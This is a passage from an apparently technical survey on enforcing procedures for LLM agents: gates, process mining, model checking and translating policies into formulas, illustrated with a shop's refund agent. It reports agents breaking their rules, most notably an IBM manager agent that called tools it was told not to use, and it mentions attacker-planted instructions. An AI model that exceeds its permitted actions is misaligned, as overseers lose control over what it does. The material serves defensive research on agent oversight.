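On seven public logs, including loan applications and prepaid travel costs, the networks recognised 56% to 81% of the points where a deviation lay ahead, averaged over the types of deviation. Correct warnings came 1.4 to 5.4 events in advance, on average, but only 4% to 20% of all warnings were correct. Grohs and colleagues accepted the false alarms because they considered a missed deviation worse.

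With that many false alarms, a shop shouldn't block refunds on a prediction. It could respond with something less disruptive, such as a reminder in the agent's prompt. This would be most useful for obligations, which a gate can't enforce by refusing calls. But the tests used recorded cases, so they don't show whether a warning would have prevented the deviation.

### State machines mined from agents' traces

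Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, applied process discovery to twelve public datasets of agent runs, including customer service, software repair and web browsing. They used failed runs as well as successful ones. Their method has four steps:

1. Turn each message or tool call into an activity, such as `search` or `edit`.
2. Arrange all the traces in a tree, in which traces with the same beginning share a branch.
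3. Merge all points in the tree that follow the same activity into one state.
4. Drop any transition that occurred only once, unless it is the only way out of its state.

The resulting machine has one state per activity plus a starting state. The machines had 7 to 43 states, and each took less than a second to build. They could replay almost every step of runs they had not been built from, with a fitness of at least 0.997. They also rejected all random traces and at least 99.9% of traces whose steps the researchers had shuffled.

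Cho and colleagues also ran a test that matters more for checking procedures. When they deleted a single step from a real trace, the machines rejected the result 61% of the time in the worst dataset and 98% in the best.

The reason is that each state records only the latest activity. Suppose the shop's log contains many copies of these two permitted traces:

- `identify`, `look_up`, `approve`, `notify`, `refund_large`, `notify`, `close`
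- `identify`, `look_up`, `notify`, `close`

In the first, the agent tells the customer about the approval before it pays. In the second, it explains that no refund is due. The mined machine has a single state for `notify`, which can come after `look_up` and before `refund_large`. It therefore accepts the sequence `identify`, `look_up`, `notify`, `refund_large`, `notify`, `close`, which includes an unapproved refund and never occurred in the log.

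The machines were more useful for prediction. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini the beginning of a run and asked it to predict the next activity. On τ²-bench's retail tasks, it was right 27.6% of the time without help, 52.9% when given typical workflows from successful runs, and 65.1% when given the mined machine's probabilities. The researchers had chosen the prompt format using these same tasks, but machines also improved predictions more than workflows did on the seven other datasets in this comparison. With one of the prompt formats, a machine built only from successful runs did slightly worse than one built from all runs.

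They tested how well each measure predicted failure using AUROC, the probability that the measure ranks a random failed run above a random successful one. A score of 0.5 is chance. Fitness scored about 0.5, so failed runs fitted the machines about as well as successful ones did. A classifier combined fitness with how often a run visited each state, how unusual its steps were and how many errors it met. It scored 0.94 on τ²-bench's telecom tasks and 0.80 on SWE-agent, a set of software repairs.

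After about a third of each run, their live monitor for SWE-agent predicted failure with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.904. Flagging every run would have scored slightly higher, at 0.914, because 84.3% of the runs failed. At about that point, the machine's features had an AUROC of 0.66, only a little better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

### Which earlier steps a call depends on

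A mined model records which steps followed one another, but one step can follow another without depending on it. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) turns repeated agent runs into a mostly fixed workflow. It treats call B as dependent on call A only if B's arguments contain a value that must have come from A.

They tested a simple version of this rule on 15,775 known dependencies in travel-booking dialogues. The rule found 94.3% of the real dependencies, and 92.8% of the dependencies it reported were real. When they instead assumed that each call depended on the one before it, only 58.4% of the reported dependencies were real.

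In one case study, an agent made 34 calls across three runs to request money through the payment service Venmo. The compiled workflow needed 11. El Yadouni and Li then rebuilt the workflow's permitted routes from two runs at a time and tested it on the third. Across the three tests, it passed 15 of 21 checks. It succeeded completely on two of the runs, but the other required a way of finding the recipient that wasn't used in the remaining two, so the workflow stopped and requested help. In a second case study, the records didn't show whether the agent should add songs to a playlist or remove them, so the system did not produce a workflow.

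This rule finds what a call needs in order to work, so it can miss steps that only the shop's policy requires. It finds that `refund` depends on `look_up` if `refund` uses an account number that `look_up` returned. But if `refund` uses nothing that `approve` returns, the rule misses the approval requirement. The shop could create a detectable dependency by having its approval system issue a number that every large refund must include.

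### Can a log show what is permitted?

The shop could use process discovery to mine a model from a log of 10,000 refunds and have a gate enforce that model, instead of translating a manual into formulas. This would capture unwritten steps that everyone takes. But it assumes that whatever people or agents did was allowed, and that whatever they never did is forbidden.

A small experiment at IBM shows how badly the first assumption can fail. In *Agentic AI Process Observability*, Fournier, Limonad and David ran a calculator application 290 times on the same sum. A manager agent was supposed to delegate the arithmetic to a calculator agent and was instructed not to call the tools itself, but in most runs it did. A model mined from this log would have the forbidden behaviour as its main path, and filtering out rare behaviour would have removed some of the compliant runs. Giving the manager an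 empty tool list wasn't enough to stop it, so the developers also had to tighten the instructions.

Keeping only successful runs doesn't solve this either, since many of the successful runs that Cao and colleagues examined contained violations. The assumption is safest where software already enforced a rule when the log was recorded. If the payment system has always refused unapproved refunds, the log contains none, but the shop is then already enforcing the rule it wanted to learn from the log.

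The second assumption fails because logs are incomplete. Fournier and colleagues calculate that it takes more than 298 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a branch that occurs in 1% of cases. By the same formula, a branch that occurs once in 1,000 cases takes about 3,000 runs. Such branches may include the procedures for a customer who has died or a payment that a bank has returned, where a wrong refusal would be especially unwelcome. El Yadouni and Li note that the traces in their own experiment show which route an agent took, but not which other routes would have worked.

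More data wouldn't fully solve this problem. Cho and colleagues cite Gold's 1967 proof that, in general, no method can identify a formal language from positive examples alone. If every large refund in the log has an approval, the log is equally consistent with a rule that requires approval and a mere habit of asking for it. Distinguishing the two requires either a case that somebody has marked as forbidden or a person who knows the rule.

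The shop can still use the mined model to find questions it needs to answer about its rules. Suppose the model shows that in 40 cases agents sent a refund before looking up the order, although the manual requires the look-up first. Someone with authority over refunds then has to decide whether those cases were breaches or whether the manual needs an exception. The gate should enforce that decision, regardless of how often agents sent the refund first.

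## Model checking a process before agents run it

Model checking uses a program to search every state that a model of the process can reach for one that breaks a given rule. The program either finds such a state and prints the steps that lead there, or proves that none exists. Because it works on a model, it can check the shop's new refund rules before they take effect, while a log shows only cases that have already happened.

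### Searching every reachable state

Suppose customers complain that the shop pays only one refund per case, even if they return several items. The shop drops that limit and lets the agent pay a separate `refund_small` for each item. Any single refund above €100 still needs approval, so the managers assume that no customer can get more than €100 without it. They use a model checker to confirm this.

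The checker combines the refund state machine with a running total of what the agent has paid without approval. It needs only the whole-euro totals from 0 to 100 and one further value, "over". Each combined state is a pair, such as (Ready, €0), and the search goes like this:

1. Put the starting pair, (Start, €0), on a list.
2. Take a pair off the list and work out every pair that could come next, trying every permitted call with every amount and every possible response.
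3. Add any pair that has not come up before to the list.
4. Report a breach if a pair contains "over". If the list runs empty first, the rule holds.

Here the checker finds a breach: `identify`, `look_up`, `refund_small` (€90), `refund_small` (€90). The customer receives €180 without approval, and a gate would have allowed every call. If the shop applies the €100 limit to the case's total refunds, the search runs out of new pairs without finding a breach, which proves the rule.

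The search follows every permitted call the agent could make at each step, so it doesn't need to predict which one the agent will choose. A safety rule proved this way holds for any language model, including one misled by an attacker's planted instruction, as long as the agent can act only through the gate. The shop doesn't have to repeat the proof when it switches to a new language model.

Many agent frameworks already store workflows as graphs that a program can search. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts these graphs automatically from four frameworks and combines them with a state machine for each temporal rule. The tool can also check that a person reviews every sensitive action. It deletes all the human-review steps from the graph and looks for a remaining path from the start to a sensitive tool, which would bypass the review.

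They tested the tool on 18 workflows that they had written themselves. It found structural defects such as dead ends in 27% and violations of a human-review policy in 55%. Because they wrote the workflows for this test, the rates are weak evidence of how common such faults are in real systems. The checks took less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 steps. For one framework, the tool identifies human review partly by step names, so a step called `human_review` that only calls another model could count as human review.

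### What a proof leaves open

Proving a safety rule doesn't prove that the work gets finished. If the formal model lets the agent choose its steps arbitrarily, it allows an agent that calls `look_up` forever, and a checker trying to prove that every case closes will return that agent as a counterexample. Engineers often add a fairness assumption, which is that a step that is repeatedly possible will eventually happen. For a language model this is a guess, and the agent that kept cycling through the same three calls under DynaGuard shows that it can be wrong.

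Sikaroudi (2026) measured both safety and completion with Concordat, a software library that offers the model only the tools permitted in the current state. On τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, the protocol had two states, and the tools that change bookings were available only if the customer's latest message contained a word such as "yes". The simulated customers objected the first time the agent asked for confirmation and agreed only if it asked again.

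| Model | Agent | Runs with an unconfirmed change | Runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | Standard | 13 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| gpt-4.1 | Concordat | 0 of 50 | 22 of 50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 29 of 128 | 112 of 128 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 0 of 128 | 105 of 128 |

The zeros were certain in advance because the gate and the measurement used the same test for a "yes". That test is crude and would accept "yes, but not that one". The differences in runs passed are small enough to be due to chance. With Haiku, the standard agent passed 13 runs that the Concordat agent failed, and in 11 of these the Concordat agent had transferred the customer to a human after repeated refusals. Sikaroudi then told the agent to restate the change and ask again. With gpt-4.1 and the new instructions, the Concordat agent made 7 such transfers and the standard agent made 11. The model and the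 instructions changed together, so the effect of the instructions alone is unknown.

A proof also assumes that the tools behave as modelled. Suppose that in the model of the payment system, either the money leaves and the tool reports success, or it stays and the tool reports failure. The checker proves that no customer gets the same refund twice. Then the payment provider sends the money but its confirmation times out, so the tool reports a failure. The agent tries again, and the customer receives €280 instead of €140. The checker would have found the double payment if someone at the shop had thought to include this third outcome in the model.

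The model can also go out of date. Xavier and colleagues point out that some frameworks let a workflow change while it runs, for instance by adding another agent. The proof then applies to a graph that is no longer in use, so the tool would have to check the new one.

### Soundness, and two rules that block each other

A process can obey every safety rule and still get stuck. Researchers in business process management therefore check workflows for soundness, which has three conditions:

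- **Option to complete**: from every state the case can reach, it can still reach the end.
- **Proper completion**: when the case reaches the end, no unfinished work remains elsewhere in the process.
- **No dead steps**: every step can happen in at least one case.

Suppose that after approving a large refund, the shop must both pay it and issue a credit note, the document that corrects the original invoice. The agent can do these in either order, then notifies the customer and closes the case. Two departments now add a rule each. The payments team wants a document behind every payment, so it forbids a refund before the credit note. The accounts team wants each credit note to quote the payment's reference number, so it forbids a credit note before the refund:

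- ¬`refund_large` W `credit_note`
- ¬`credit_note` W `refund_large`

The table shows which call can move the case forward in each state:

| State | Payments rule only | Accounts rule only | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | `credit_note` | `refund_large` | none |
| Credit note issued, refund unpaid | `refund_large` | unreachable | unreachable |
| Refund paid, no credit note | unreachable | `credit_note` | unreachable |
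| Both done | `notify` | `notify` | unreachable |

Each rule only fixes the order of two steps, but together they create a deadlock, a state in which an unfinished case cannot move forward. The checker finds the deadlock after the steps `identify`, `look_up` and `approve`. The process therefore lacks the option to complete, and paying a large refund is a dead step.

Without this check, the shop would probably discover the problem on its first large refund, when the gate refused both calls. A shield would detect the dead end earlier, but could avoid it only by blocking `approve`, which would prevent all large refunds. Changing the process is better. For example, the payment system could reserve a reference number before it pays, so that the credit note can include it.

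Concordat checks for an option to complete when a developer defines an agent. It also checks agents that other teams derive from an existing one. In Sikaroudi's example, the original refund agent must verify the customer, propose a refund and get a person's approval. A developer creates a faster version with a tool called `instant_refund` that leads straight to the paid state. The library rejects this version before it can run, and prints the shortcut and the route the original requires.

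Soundness requires only that the process has some way to finish, even if it depends on the finance team agreeing. A shop that can't count on that agreement needs the stricter test that shields use.

### When the search becomes too large

The search for split refunds involves at most 8 × 102 = 816 pairs. If the shop counted in cents, there would be 10,002 possible totals and up to 80,016 pairs. Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of pairs, so twenty multiply it by about a million. Modelling several orders together also multiplies it, as with the single machine for ten orders. This growth, called state explosion, is the main practical limit on model checking.

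One remedy is to check a single order when the rule concerns only one order. Another is abstraction, which replaces exact data with a few categories. The shop's model could record the refund total only as "within the limit" or "over". After a second small refund, either category could apply, so the checker follows both. It can't miss a breach, but it may report one that can't happen, such as two refunds of €20 exceeding €100. Someone then has to add enough detail to the model to rule out the false alarm.

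If the data have no upper limit, the problem can become undecidable, meaning that no program can give a correct answer in every case. Suppose a refund case can have any number of open claims against suppliers and any number against couriers, and some steps require that no claims of one kind are open. The two numbers then work as counters that the process can raise, lower and compare with zero. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program, so someone could write a process that reaches a breach if and only if a given program eventually stops. A checker that always answered correctly could then tell whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

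This doesn't affect a gate, which reads one finite trace at a time. For model checking, the shop can cap open claims at, say, 50 of each kind, which leaves only 51 × 51 = 2,601 combinations. The number of customer names can often stay unlimited if each case involves only a few names and the rules depend only on whether two names are the same, because the specific names then don't affect the result.

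### Using the agent's actual habits

Probabilistic model checking estimates how likely an agent is to take each step, so it can distinguish a careful agent from a reckless one, unlike a model that treats the agent's choices as arbitrary. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) learns these probabilities from recorded runs. It reduces each situation to the answers to a few yes-or-no questions and counts how often one situation follows another. The result is a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability for each transition. In the paper's household example, the stove came on in 31 of the 184 recorded steps from the state in which it was off and the agent was in the kitchen, a probability of 16.85%.

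Suppose the shop's agent has just paid a refund. At each step it notifies the customer with a probability of 90%, looks up the order again with 8%, and stops with 2%. Let *x* be the probability that the customer eventually hears about the refund. Another look-up leaves the case where it was, so:

*x* = 0.90 + 0.08*x*

This gives *x* = 0.90 / 0.92, or about 97.8%. The shop gets an estimate for an obligation that no safety proof can guarantee.

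ProbGuard uses a standard model checker called PRISM to calculate the probability that a run will stay safe, and intervenes if it falls below a threshold. Wang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini, an older model, on simulated household tasks:

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warn the agent | 90% | 14.07% | 47.74% |
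| Stop the run | 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the run | 90% | 2.60% | 10.42% |

Stopping the agent at the 90% threshold prevented nearly all unsafe behavior but also most of the work. Warnings gave a much better balance between safety and completed work. Wang and colleagues measured false alarms only in simulated driving, with software that isn't a language model. The monitor flagged no safe drives at a threshold of 30%, but it flagged 75% of them at a threshold of 50% and all of them at 70%.

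The probabilities are also rough. Wang and colleagues used 30 recorded runs per task, but they calculate that a formal guarantee would take between 185 and about 100,000, depending on the setting and the strength of the guarantee. Their model also assumes that the next step depends only on the current state. If the shop's agent has already looked up the same order five times after paying, it is probably stuck in a loop, but the calculated chance that the customer will hear about the refund is still 97.8%. The probabilities would need to be measured again for each new language model.

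### Dividing one protocol among several agents

Suppose the shop now splits the work among three participants. A requester talks to the customer, an approver decides on large refunds, and a payer holds the payment credential. A model checker can search all their combined states, but unread messages between participants add many more states.

Protocol engineers often start instead from a global protocol, which describes all the messages between participants. A program then derives each participant's part, a step called projection. In multiparty session types, the global protocol is a type that lists who sends what to whom and in which order, while in choreographic programming it is a complete program that includes the participants' calculations. *A Synthetic Reconstruction of Multiparty Session Types* (2025) describes the classical method, in which developers project the global type onto a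 local type for each participant and check that participant's program against it. A language model can't be checked like a program, as Sikaroudi notes, so a monitor has to enforce its local type while the model runs.

The shop's global protocol could be:

1. The requester sends `request` to the approver.
2. If the approver agrees, it sends `pay` to the payer and `approved` to the requester. The payer pays the refund and sends `receipt` to the requester.
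3. If the approver doesn't agree, it sends `cancel` to the payer and `refused` to the requester.

Projection keeps only the steps that involve a given participant:

| Participant | Local rules |
|---|---|
| Requester | Send `request` to the approver. Wait for `approved` or `refused`. After `approved`, wait for `receipt` from the payer. |
| Approver | Wait for `request`. Send either `pay` to the payer and `approved` to the requester, or `cancel` to the payer and `refused` to the requester. |
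| Payer | Wait for `pay` or `cancel`. After `pay`, pay the refund and send `receipt` to the requester. After `cancel`, end. |

Every message that one participant waits for is one that another sends, so nobody waits forever if all three follow their rules.

Suppose that, to save messages, the approver informs only the requester. The payer must still pay after an approval and do nothing after a refusal, but it observes the same thing in both cases. Projection fails because no local rule can let the payer distinguish the two branches. *Asynchronous Global Protocols, Precisely* (2025) gives the general condition that a participant that takes no part in a choice needs a single local type that fits every branch. Such a type would exist if the payer had to archive the request either way, but none fits both "pay" and "do nothing". *An Automata-theoretic Basis for Specification and Type Checking of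 Multiparty Protocols* (2025) calls such a protocol "not projectable".

Some projection programs also reject protocols that would work. The simplest method, plain merging, requires a participant who isn't involved in a choice to have identical instructions in every branch. If the protocol records the approver's choice in its message to the payer, plain merging rejects the working version above, because the requester then waits for `approved` in one branch and `refused` in the other. Full merging lets the requester wait for either message. *Multiparty Session Typing, Embedded* (2025) notes that plain merging is easier to support but leaves many protocols without a projection. According to *What is a Good Projection?* (2026), an algorithm may reject one way of writing a protocol and accept another. A rejection may therefore call for rewriting the protocol rather than changing the process.

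### Telling every agent which branch was taken

*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) avoids failed projections by adding the missing messages. In its system, ZipperGen, every choice and loop has an owner. When the owner decides, the program informs each participant in any of the branches. In the shop, the payer would receive the approver's decision even if whoever wrote the protocol had forgotten to include that message.

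Such messages are sometimes unavoidable. In an example from Bollig and colleagues, agent A tosses a coin until it lands tails, and agent B must do one piece of work per round. Only A knows the results, so B can't know when to stop unless A sends a signal each round.

Bollig and colleagues proved, with a computer checking every step, that the resulting programs are free of deadlocks whatever the language models write. The guarantee assumes that loops end, and they leave for future work the case where a model call never returns. It also covers only coordination. In their introductory workflow, a person reviews a plan while another agent is already carrying it out, and the review affects only the final summary. This workflow doesn't deadlock, but a shop that copied its design for refunds could pay before the approver had finished reading. To prevent that, the global workflow has to place the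 payment after the approval, and projection then preserves that order.

A small experiment by Bollig and colleagues shows the same limit. Language models wrote workflows that divided an arithmetic problem among three calculators, with a special convention for division by zero. GPT-4.1 wrote a valid workflow on the first attempt in all ten runs, but only six gave the right answer. The other four workflows coordinated the calculators correctly but applied the convention to the wrong part of the calculation.

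### Agents with goals of their own

A protocol describes what each participant should do but gives them no reason to do it. In a standard choreography, a buyer accepts any price within budget, but a buyer's agent might hold out for less, and a seller's agent might adjust the price based on what it believes about the buyer. *Pact* (Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by adding choices and preferences to the protocol, so that a program can analyse it as a game. Its design is still preliminary.

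De Giacomo and colleagues bring goals into business processes more generally. In their framework, a strategy fixes an agent's next action for every possible history of the case, and a guardrail is the set of strategies that the organisation allows. Model checking tests whether a rule holds whichever allowed strategies the agents follow. This can prove more than a search over all permitted calls, because it excludes agents that don't try to reach their goals. But the proof no longer applies to an agent that acts outside the guardrail, so something has to detect when that happens.

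A guardrail on strategies can also flag a step that the process permits. In the travel-expense process, the flowchart lets the expense handler deny any customer-facing claim, but the handler's goal requires approving well-documented claims. If the handler denies one, no strategy that achieves this goal could have produced that history.

De Giacomo and colleagues hold an agent responsible when none of its allowed strategies fits the history any longer. They blame its last move, because at least one allowed strategy still fitted before then. In the example, they blame the handler for denying the claim, not the traveller for submitting it.

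Constructing such a guardrail is 2EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the time grows roughly like 2^(2^*n*), where *n* is the size of the process and goals. For *n* = 5 this is about 4 billion steps, and for *n* = 6 about 18 billion billion. Once built, the guardrail reads the history in a single pass, so checking time grows only linearly with the history's length. De Giacomo and colleagues point out that a related problem for finite traces has the same worst case, but practical tools for it scale well. They haven't implemented their own method, so its running time on real processes is unknown.

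The framework also assumes that every agent can observe the entire history. Agents that pass work to each other in written summaries usually can't.

### What gets lost between agents

Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, measured what happens to the facts that compliance depends on when agents hand work to each other. They used 100 variants of a bank's identity and money-laundering checks and compared three set-ups: one agent handling the whole case; three agents working in sequence on intake, research and the decision; and a coordinator delegating tasks to specialists. In the two multi-agent set-ups, each agent received only the previous agent's written summary or report, without the tool results behind it.

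The table shows how many of the relevant facts that an agent had discovered were lost on the way to the agent that needed them. It covers the tasks in which a fact had to cross two handoffs in the divided set-ups:

| Set-up | Qwen2.5-32B | gpt-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0 of 16 | 0 of 27 |
| Three agents in sequence | 9 of 16 (56%) | 1 of 30 (3%) |
| Coordinator with specialists | 22 of 26 (85%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

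The single agent's figures are zero because it has no handoff at which to lose anything. Dividing the work did help Qwen discover relevant facts. Across all its tasks, the coordinator's team discovered one in 27 of 100 runs, compared with 16 for the single agent, but then lost the fact in 22 of those 27 runs.

The losses caused both missed checks and needless escalations. In one group of tasks, the lost fact was the identity of a company's hidden owner, so nobody screened the owner. In another, a customer had the same name as a politically exposed person, someone whose public office calls for extra checks. The date of birth and nationality showed that they were different people. When the summary left out these details, the deciding agent escalated the innocent customer's case.

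In such cases, one agent makes the mistake and another breaks the rule. An investigator who looks only at the last move would blame the deciding agent, although it may have acted sensibly on the summary it received. To find the cause, the investigator also needs the handoffs and the tool results that came before them.

These results are weak evidence about today's strongest models. The two models tested are old, and gpt-4.1-mini already lost far fewer facts than Qwen. Only 8 of 596 runs completed the task within policy, and even the single agent rarely did so. The test for whether a fact survived the handoff looked for set terms, so it may have counted some paraphrases as losses.

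Li and Wang suggest structured handoffs that specify what a summary must contain. A typed protocol could enforce this, for example by requiring every message to the deciding agent to include a field for the sanctions check result. The monitor would reject a message without that field, but it couldn't check whether an agent had filled it in correctly. The monitor can fill in the field itself when a database already holds the fact, so that the result doesn't depend on an agent's summary.

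## Manuals that are ambiguous or silent

A gate enforces formulas, but the shop wrote its manual in ordinary language for employees. Someone has to translate the manual into formulas, and the translation may not match it. The manual may also leave a case open, so that no translation could be correct. Either fault violates the fifth premise, that the rules forbid what the organisation would forbid and allow what the work needs.

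### A gift with two correct specifications

The shop's manual requires the agent to confirm the customer's identity before paying a refund. It has no rule about gifts. A man buys a €60 lamp through his account and has it sent to his sister as a gift. The lamp doesn't work, so she writes to the shop with the order number from the packing slip and asks for a refund. The agent checks that her name and address match the delivery details, opens the order and proposes to pay her €60.

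One analyst takes "customer" to mean the account holder and writes:

¬`refund` W `identify_holder`

Another also counts the person who received the goods:

¬`refund` W (`identify_holder` ∨ `identify_recipient`)

The trace so far is `identify_recipient`, `look_up`, and the next event would be `refund_small`. The refund would permanently violate the rule under the first formula, but under the second, `identify_recipient` has already permanently satisfied it. The first analyst can argue that the brother paid for the lamp and that anyone might find a packing slip. The second can argue that the sister has the broken lamp and nobody else has a reason to complain. Both formulas are well formed and consistent with the shop's other rules, so a solver or model checker would accept either.

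### Four kinds of fault

The gift is a case of silence. Manuals also fail in three other ways, which need different repairs:

| Fault | Rule in the manual | Case | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague word | Returned items must be unused | A customer tried the headphones for two hours | A threshold, or someone to judge |
| Conflicting clauses | The shop refunds faulty items. It never refunds sale items. | A faulty sale item | An order of priority |
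| Silence | Confirm the customer's identity | The recipient of a gift | A new rule |
| Clear rule, unwanted result | No refund later than 30 days after delivery | The customer reported the fault on day 20, and the shop took three weeks to reply | An exception |

Once the clauses are written as formulas, a program can find some of the conflicts between them. For example, if two clauses conflict over faulty sale items, no permitted trace can contain such an item. The program can't find cases the manual leaves out this way, because a formula has no symbol for a case that nobody thought of. The hardest fault to notice is a clause that gives a definite but wrong answer, because the agent follows it.

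Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, describe an example from the retail policy of τ-bench. The policy lets customers exchange an item only for a different option of the same product, such as another colour. One customer receives a broken chair and wants the same chair again. The rule forbids this exchange, but the benchmark's expected answer allows it.

Choi and colleagues distinguish the specified policy, which follows from the text, from the required policy, which is what the organisation needs. The policy gap is the set of situation-action pairs for which the two policies lead to different verdicts. A gate that enforces the text perfectly will be wrong on every pair in that set.

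### How people get the formulas wrong

Even where the manual is clear, people often write the wrong formula. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, began their study after a speaker at a research colloquium made a mistake while introducing temporal logic and nobody in the audience spotted it. They asked two groups of students and a group of researchers to translate short English sentences into formulas, and formulas into English:

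| Group | Wrong formulas | Wrong English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers who had met the logic before | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, a year later | 47% | 24% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out "always" (G). In the shop, the rule that a notification follows every refund is G(`refund` → F `notify`). Without the G, the formula applies only to the first event of the case. That event is normally `identify` or `look_up`, so the formula is true whatever happens later, and a monitor would report "satisfied for good" before the agent had refunded anything.

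Some of the errors came from ambiguous English. In the larger student group, 18 answers were correct formulas for a reasonable interpretation that the researchers hadn't intended. For example, "Blue will turn on" can mean that the blue light is on now or later, or that it must be off before it turns on.

Rules from real compliance documents are harder. Czepa, Amiri and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic, event processing language*, gave 215 students rules from lending, hospital care and building renovation. Each student used one of three languages, and three experts graded how well the answers captured the meaning:

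| Language | Bachelor's students, average score | Master's students, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear temporal logic | 28% | 31% |
| Templates such as "*a* precedes *b*" | 50% | 47% |
| A query language for streams of events | 38% | 50% |

The templates are close to those of Declare, so a shop has good reason to start from Declare. The students had a week to prepare and worked on paper, so a specialist with software would probably do better. But participants with at least a year of industrial experience also averaged only 31% in temporal logic. Confidence was also a poor guide to correctness. In the master's group that used temporal logic, 46% of responses were given with confidence.

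The article itself wrongly gives ¬*activity 2* U *activity 1* as the formula for the rule that activity 2 must not happen unless activity 1 already has. The strong until also requires activity 1 to happen at some point, which the English sentence doesn't. The shop's approval rule uses the weak until to avoid this requirement. About half of Greenman and colleagues' larger student group confused the two kinds of until in the same way when reading formulas.

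### How models fill the gaps

Language models can write the formulas instead. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro translate instructions, tool descriptions and a policy into Cedar, an Amazon Web Services language for writing rules about who may do what. A program checked each draft for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that had no effect. A second model compared the draft with the original text and sent back criticism.

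Mondl and colleagues used a synthetic policy of 88 rules for agents that work with medical records. The policy came from *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), which argues that simple symbolic checks can enforce many stated requirements, but that some still need a model's judgement. Researchers had coded 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues replayed runs that had not breached those 23 rules with the hand-coded checks in place. The new rules would still have blocked 167 of 300 ordinary runs and 42 of 49 runs with manipulative prompts.

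Mondl and colleagues take this as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy. That is probably true, but rules that are too strict could produce the same figures. The new rules blocked 85 of the 86 ordinary runs in which the agent tried to change a record. Many of those changes may have lacked a confirmation that the policy requires. The experiment measured coverage and didn't test whether an agent could still do its job under the rules.

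The published rules show what happened to the less definite parts of the policy:

| Policy | Cedar rule |
|---|---|
| Retrieve only what is needed | No query for more than 50 records |
| If an entry looks like a duplicate, confirm that the user wants it | No duplicates |
| Don't assume missing details | No rule |

The number 50 isn't in the policy. According to a comment in the code, legitimate queries in the test data rarely exceed 10 records, so 50 is a reasonable guess, but it now has the force of a rule. The ban on duplicates replaced a question to the user because the recorded runs had no event for the user's answer. The Cedar set allows whatever no rule forbids, so leaving out a clause permits whatever that clause would have restricted.

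Another comment records that an earlier rule mistranslated the policy by blocking every urgent order, although the policy allows urgent orders at the user's request. The rule was valid Cedar and contradicted no other rule, so only comparing it with the policy text could reveal the error. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that translation by language models makes formal rules easier to obtain but leaves a gap in meaning that nobody has closed. One tool it describes, NL2Spec, asks the user about ambiguous requirements, which at least keeps the model from choosing an interpretation unnoticed.

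### Why passing the tests proves little

New rules can be checked by running test traces through them, but the traces may miss cases where the rules matter. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write rules for Agent-C from the written policy and compared them with their own. Claude's rules tended to include extra checks. On ordinary retail tasks with the small model Qwen3-8B, both sets gave 100% conformance and 42.11% utility. These identical scores don't show whether the extra checks were redundant or the runs never reached a case where they mattered.

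Two specifications have the same meaning only if they give the same verdict on every possible trace. The shop's seven events can form 7^6 = 117,649 traces of six events alone. Czepa, Tran and colleagues (2016) note in *Plausibility Checking of Formal Business Process Specifications in Linear Temporal Logic* that manual testing usually covers only a few cases. If one translator writes the approval limit as "more than €100" and another as "€100 or more", tests with refunds of €20 and €140 pass under both, and only a test with a refund of exactly €100 can reveal the difference.

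The person who writes the tests also has to interpret the manual. If they assume that the customer is always the account holder, none of their traces will contain a gift recipient, and both of the analysts' formulas will pass. MENTOR uses one model to write the rules and another to write test traces from the same manual, so its loop can fail in the same way if the two models share an assumption.

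A program can compare two formal specifications exactly, however. It turns both into state machines and either proves that they permit the same traces or prints a trace that only one of them permits. For the analysts' formulas, together with the shop's other rules, it could print `identify_recipient`, `look_up`, `refund_small`, `notify`, `close`. A manager can decide whether that case is acceptable without knowing temporal logic. So it would be worth having two people translate the manual independently, even though this finds only the points on which they disagree.

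### One return policy, four models

A shop could let the agent read the manual itself instead of translating it into a formal model. Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues tested this in *DRIP-R* (May 2026) with Amazon's real return policy. They wrote 40 return requests that depended on ambiguous clauses. In one, a customer wants to return headphones tested for about two hours, a charger used once and an unopened laptop cover, while the policy asks for "original or unused condition". They paired each request with ten simulated customers and ran four models on all 400 scenarios. The agent could give a full or partial refund, refund by gift card, refuse, replace the item or pass the case to a person, and the customer could also give up.

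All four models reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of scenarios, and each reached a different one in 13.3%. Outcomes also varied between runs of the same model. On 98 scenarios that each model handled three times, two runs agreed 69.5% of the time for GPT-4.1, 34.2% for GPT-5 and 28.6% for gpt-oss-120b. Some of this variation came from the simulated customer, whose messages also changed between runs.

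These rates don't apply to ordinary returns, because Borkakoty and colleagues selected the requests for being ambiguous, and 35 of the 40 had already produced different answers when they ran one model three times. Three human annotators, who saw only the policy and ten of the requests, also found them hard. They marked an average of 4.1 outcomes per request as plausible and disagreed about at least one outcome in nine of the ten requests. A better model wouldn't remove that disagreement, because the policy doesn't specify an answer.

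Borkakoty and colleagues used 80 scenarios to compare the original policy with a version that resolved each ambiguity, and with an added instruction that dictated the result. Clarifying the policy raised a judge model's ratings in 14 of 16 combinations of model and measure. On average, the added instruction did worse than the clarification on every measure, which the researchers attribute to its forcing some agents into decisions that contradicted their reasoning. The instruction was only part of the prompt, so the result doesn't show how a gate would perform. It does suggest that a shop should correct the manual as well as the gate.

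### When the tools settle the question

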